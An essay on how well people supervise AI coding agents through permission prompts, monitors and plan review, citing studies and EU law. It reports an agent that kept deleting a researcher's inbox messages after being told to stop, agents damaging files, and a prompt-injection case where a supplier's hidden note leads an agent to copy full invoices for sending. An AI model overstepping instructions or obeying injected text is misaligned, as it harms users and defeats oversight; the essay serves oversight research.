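Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A quarter of sessions start with permission requests switched off.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, although many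 interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most commonly interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and next most commonly because the agent was slow or doing too much.

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 programmers about permission requests. Almost half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

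A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have required a person's approval, and a monitor that reviewed them in place of a person approved 713. Somebody has to plant dangerous requests to find out whether people notice them.

Anthropic tested human approval of an AI agent's actions with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, one request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, while a monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. About 17 per cent of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who saw it after fifty or more requests.

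Anthropic was about to replace human approval with the monitor, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a comparison between different people, some of whom may simply have been hastier. Even so, routine approval would look like a dependable safeguard only if the study were badly wrong.

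### Why consenting is easier than refusing

An agent's request, like a Ming draft rescript, is easier to approve than to refuse. A person can approve it with one click, but refusing may mean explaining what is wrong or doing the work by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort.

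The agent also chooses which action to put to the person for approval. Its request leaves out the alternatives and sometimes doesn't explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved requests that gave them too little information. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain commands that damage files.

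Plans give people more of a choice, because work has not started and changing direction is still easy. Japanese officials got the same benefit by talking to colleagues before they circulated a document. But the 39 per cent rejection rate is weak evidence that people spot danger in plans, since a user may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

When fifteen officials in a Japanese ministry put their seals on a decision, nobody might be responsible for it. An AI agent's request usually goes to one person, who can be held responsible for the whole decision because the log shows that they clicked "approve", even though the developer chose the default settings, the employer chose the rules, and a monitor may have allowed the earlier steps. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the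 impact of a crash.

### What reviewers need to see

Some harmful actions look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is the intended recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

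They gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed different groups different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
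| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped considerably, but it took more time and led to a few wrongly refused requests. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but the estimated difference of about 8 points is uncertain and could range from a 20-point improvement to a slight worsening. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the last two groups did equally badly, each approving 7 of 30.

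On average, half the requests these reviewers saw were unsafe, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw only one unsafe request in a whole session. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two groups' results, though their tasks also differed. Careful reading is also slow. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take more than six and a half hours.

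A display that helps people find an agent's errors faster can also make them overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched people use an agent to order a pizza. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a display shouldn't be judged by speed or by how much users like it.

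Supervision helped more in a study of websites designed to trick visitors, for instance with hidden terms. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. They often just stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

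### Five reviewers

Adding reviewers can fail to fix careless review, as adding seals did in Japan. Suppose one person, working alone, catches 60 per cent of bad actions. Five such people checking independently will miss only about 1 per cent. But if each relies on the others and catches only 20 per cent, the five together will miss about 33 per cent, little better than the 40 per cent missed by one careful person.

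Five careful reviewers can also share a blind spot, as copies of one monitor do, if they all read the same misleading request. Suppose a quarter of bad actions look harmless on the screen, and a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the rest. That reviewer catches 60 per cent of all bad actions, but four more reviewers would also miss the quarter that look harmless.

| Reviewers | Bad actions missed |
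|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 40% |
| Five, checking independently | 1% |
| Five, each relying on the others | 33% |
| Five careful ones, when the request hides a quarter of the harm | 25% |

In Anthropic's figures, the monitor's mistakes overlapped with the human testers'. The monitor let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of these. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these at the same rate as the other dangerous commands. Presumably the commands the monitor missed also looked less alarming to people. Adding routine human approval after the monitor would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

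### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Organisations that use such systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who has seen the first one's answer may just agree with it.

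Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They will also not cover many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. For example, a system that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that books travel generally is not.

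EU data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they seriously affect someone, and generally lets that person ask for human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's automated score could itself be such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A company therefore cannot count on a token human sign-off to avoid the rule. But neither law specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch, so an organisation could appoint a trained reviewer with the power to stop the system and still not know whether that person notices errors.

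### Fewer requests for graver actions

The most promising remedy is to ask people less often and about more serious actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises companies that get too many trivial requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, want agents to request approval before actions that are serious and hard to reverse. Of the 63 public documents about agents they examined, only 6 clearly explained where such checks occur, and only 2 clearly explained how to repair a mistake.

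Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. If only irreversible actions needed approval, 10,000 actions would produce 80 requests at that rate instead of OpenAI's 720, and a person spending 33 seconds on each would finish in about 45 minutes.

There is less evidence that people use the saved attention well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. When a model handled eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person, people blocked 53.9 per cent, so removing trivial requests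 did not help. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and some people may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

A third group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which put off the decision. They then blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing the rules had made them feel protected.

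Somebody also has to decide which actions are grave. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer. In an early test, Anthropic's monitor missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A person who sees only what the monitor stops would not learn of those nine. Niu has a similar worry about software that selects what a decision-maker reads. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

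### A name, a reason and a test

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement where responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". They argue that these sinks result from how people design institutions and are not an inevitable result of using AI. Their first rule is to keep clear lines of human accountability. Naming one person for each important approval would do this and discourage reviewers from relying on each other, but it is fair only if that person has the time to check and the authority to refuse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a named person keep the final verdict, but warns that a reviewer may see too little or arrive too late.

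Written reasons slow people down and give later investigators something to read. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends that doctors explicitly confirm an AI system's recommendation before it enters a patient's record. But people who must give reasons soon learn a phrase that is always accepted, or have a model write the reason for them. Writing something before the agent acts may be more useful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that found people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing it. A user could state the limits of a task at the start, as the user with the invoices did, and the software could show those words beside every serious request for approval.

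Of these remedies, only planted test cases measure whether review works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to exercise independent judgment. Airports already test screeners' attention by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images they examine. An organisation could plant ten dangerous requests in a reviewer's ordinary work over a few months and set the software to discard any the reviewer approves. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of dangerous requests should stop about six, while one who approves requests with little scrutiny should stop perhaps two. The tests would also remind reviewers that bad requests exist. However, they have to resemble real requests, or reviewers will learn to recognise them, and managers have to be willing to act on an embarrassing score.

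### A record and a pause

An approval that rarely stops anything can still be useful because it leaves a record of who allowed an action and what that person knew. The record should include the exact request, so that others can later tell a careless reviewer from one who saw a misleading description. Hossain and colleagues also want the software to check again if the details change after a person has approved them. Japan's Finance Ministry lacked such a safeguard when its staff rewrote the Moritomo documents.

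The pause gives people a chance to change their minds, which matters most for the few actions that nobody can undo. But the software has to enforce it, because an agent can fail to follow a written instruction. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. If the mail program had required a click from her before deleting anything, the messages would have stayed in her inbox unless she approved.
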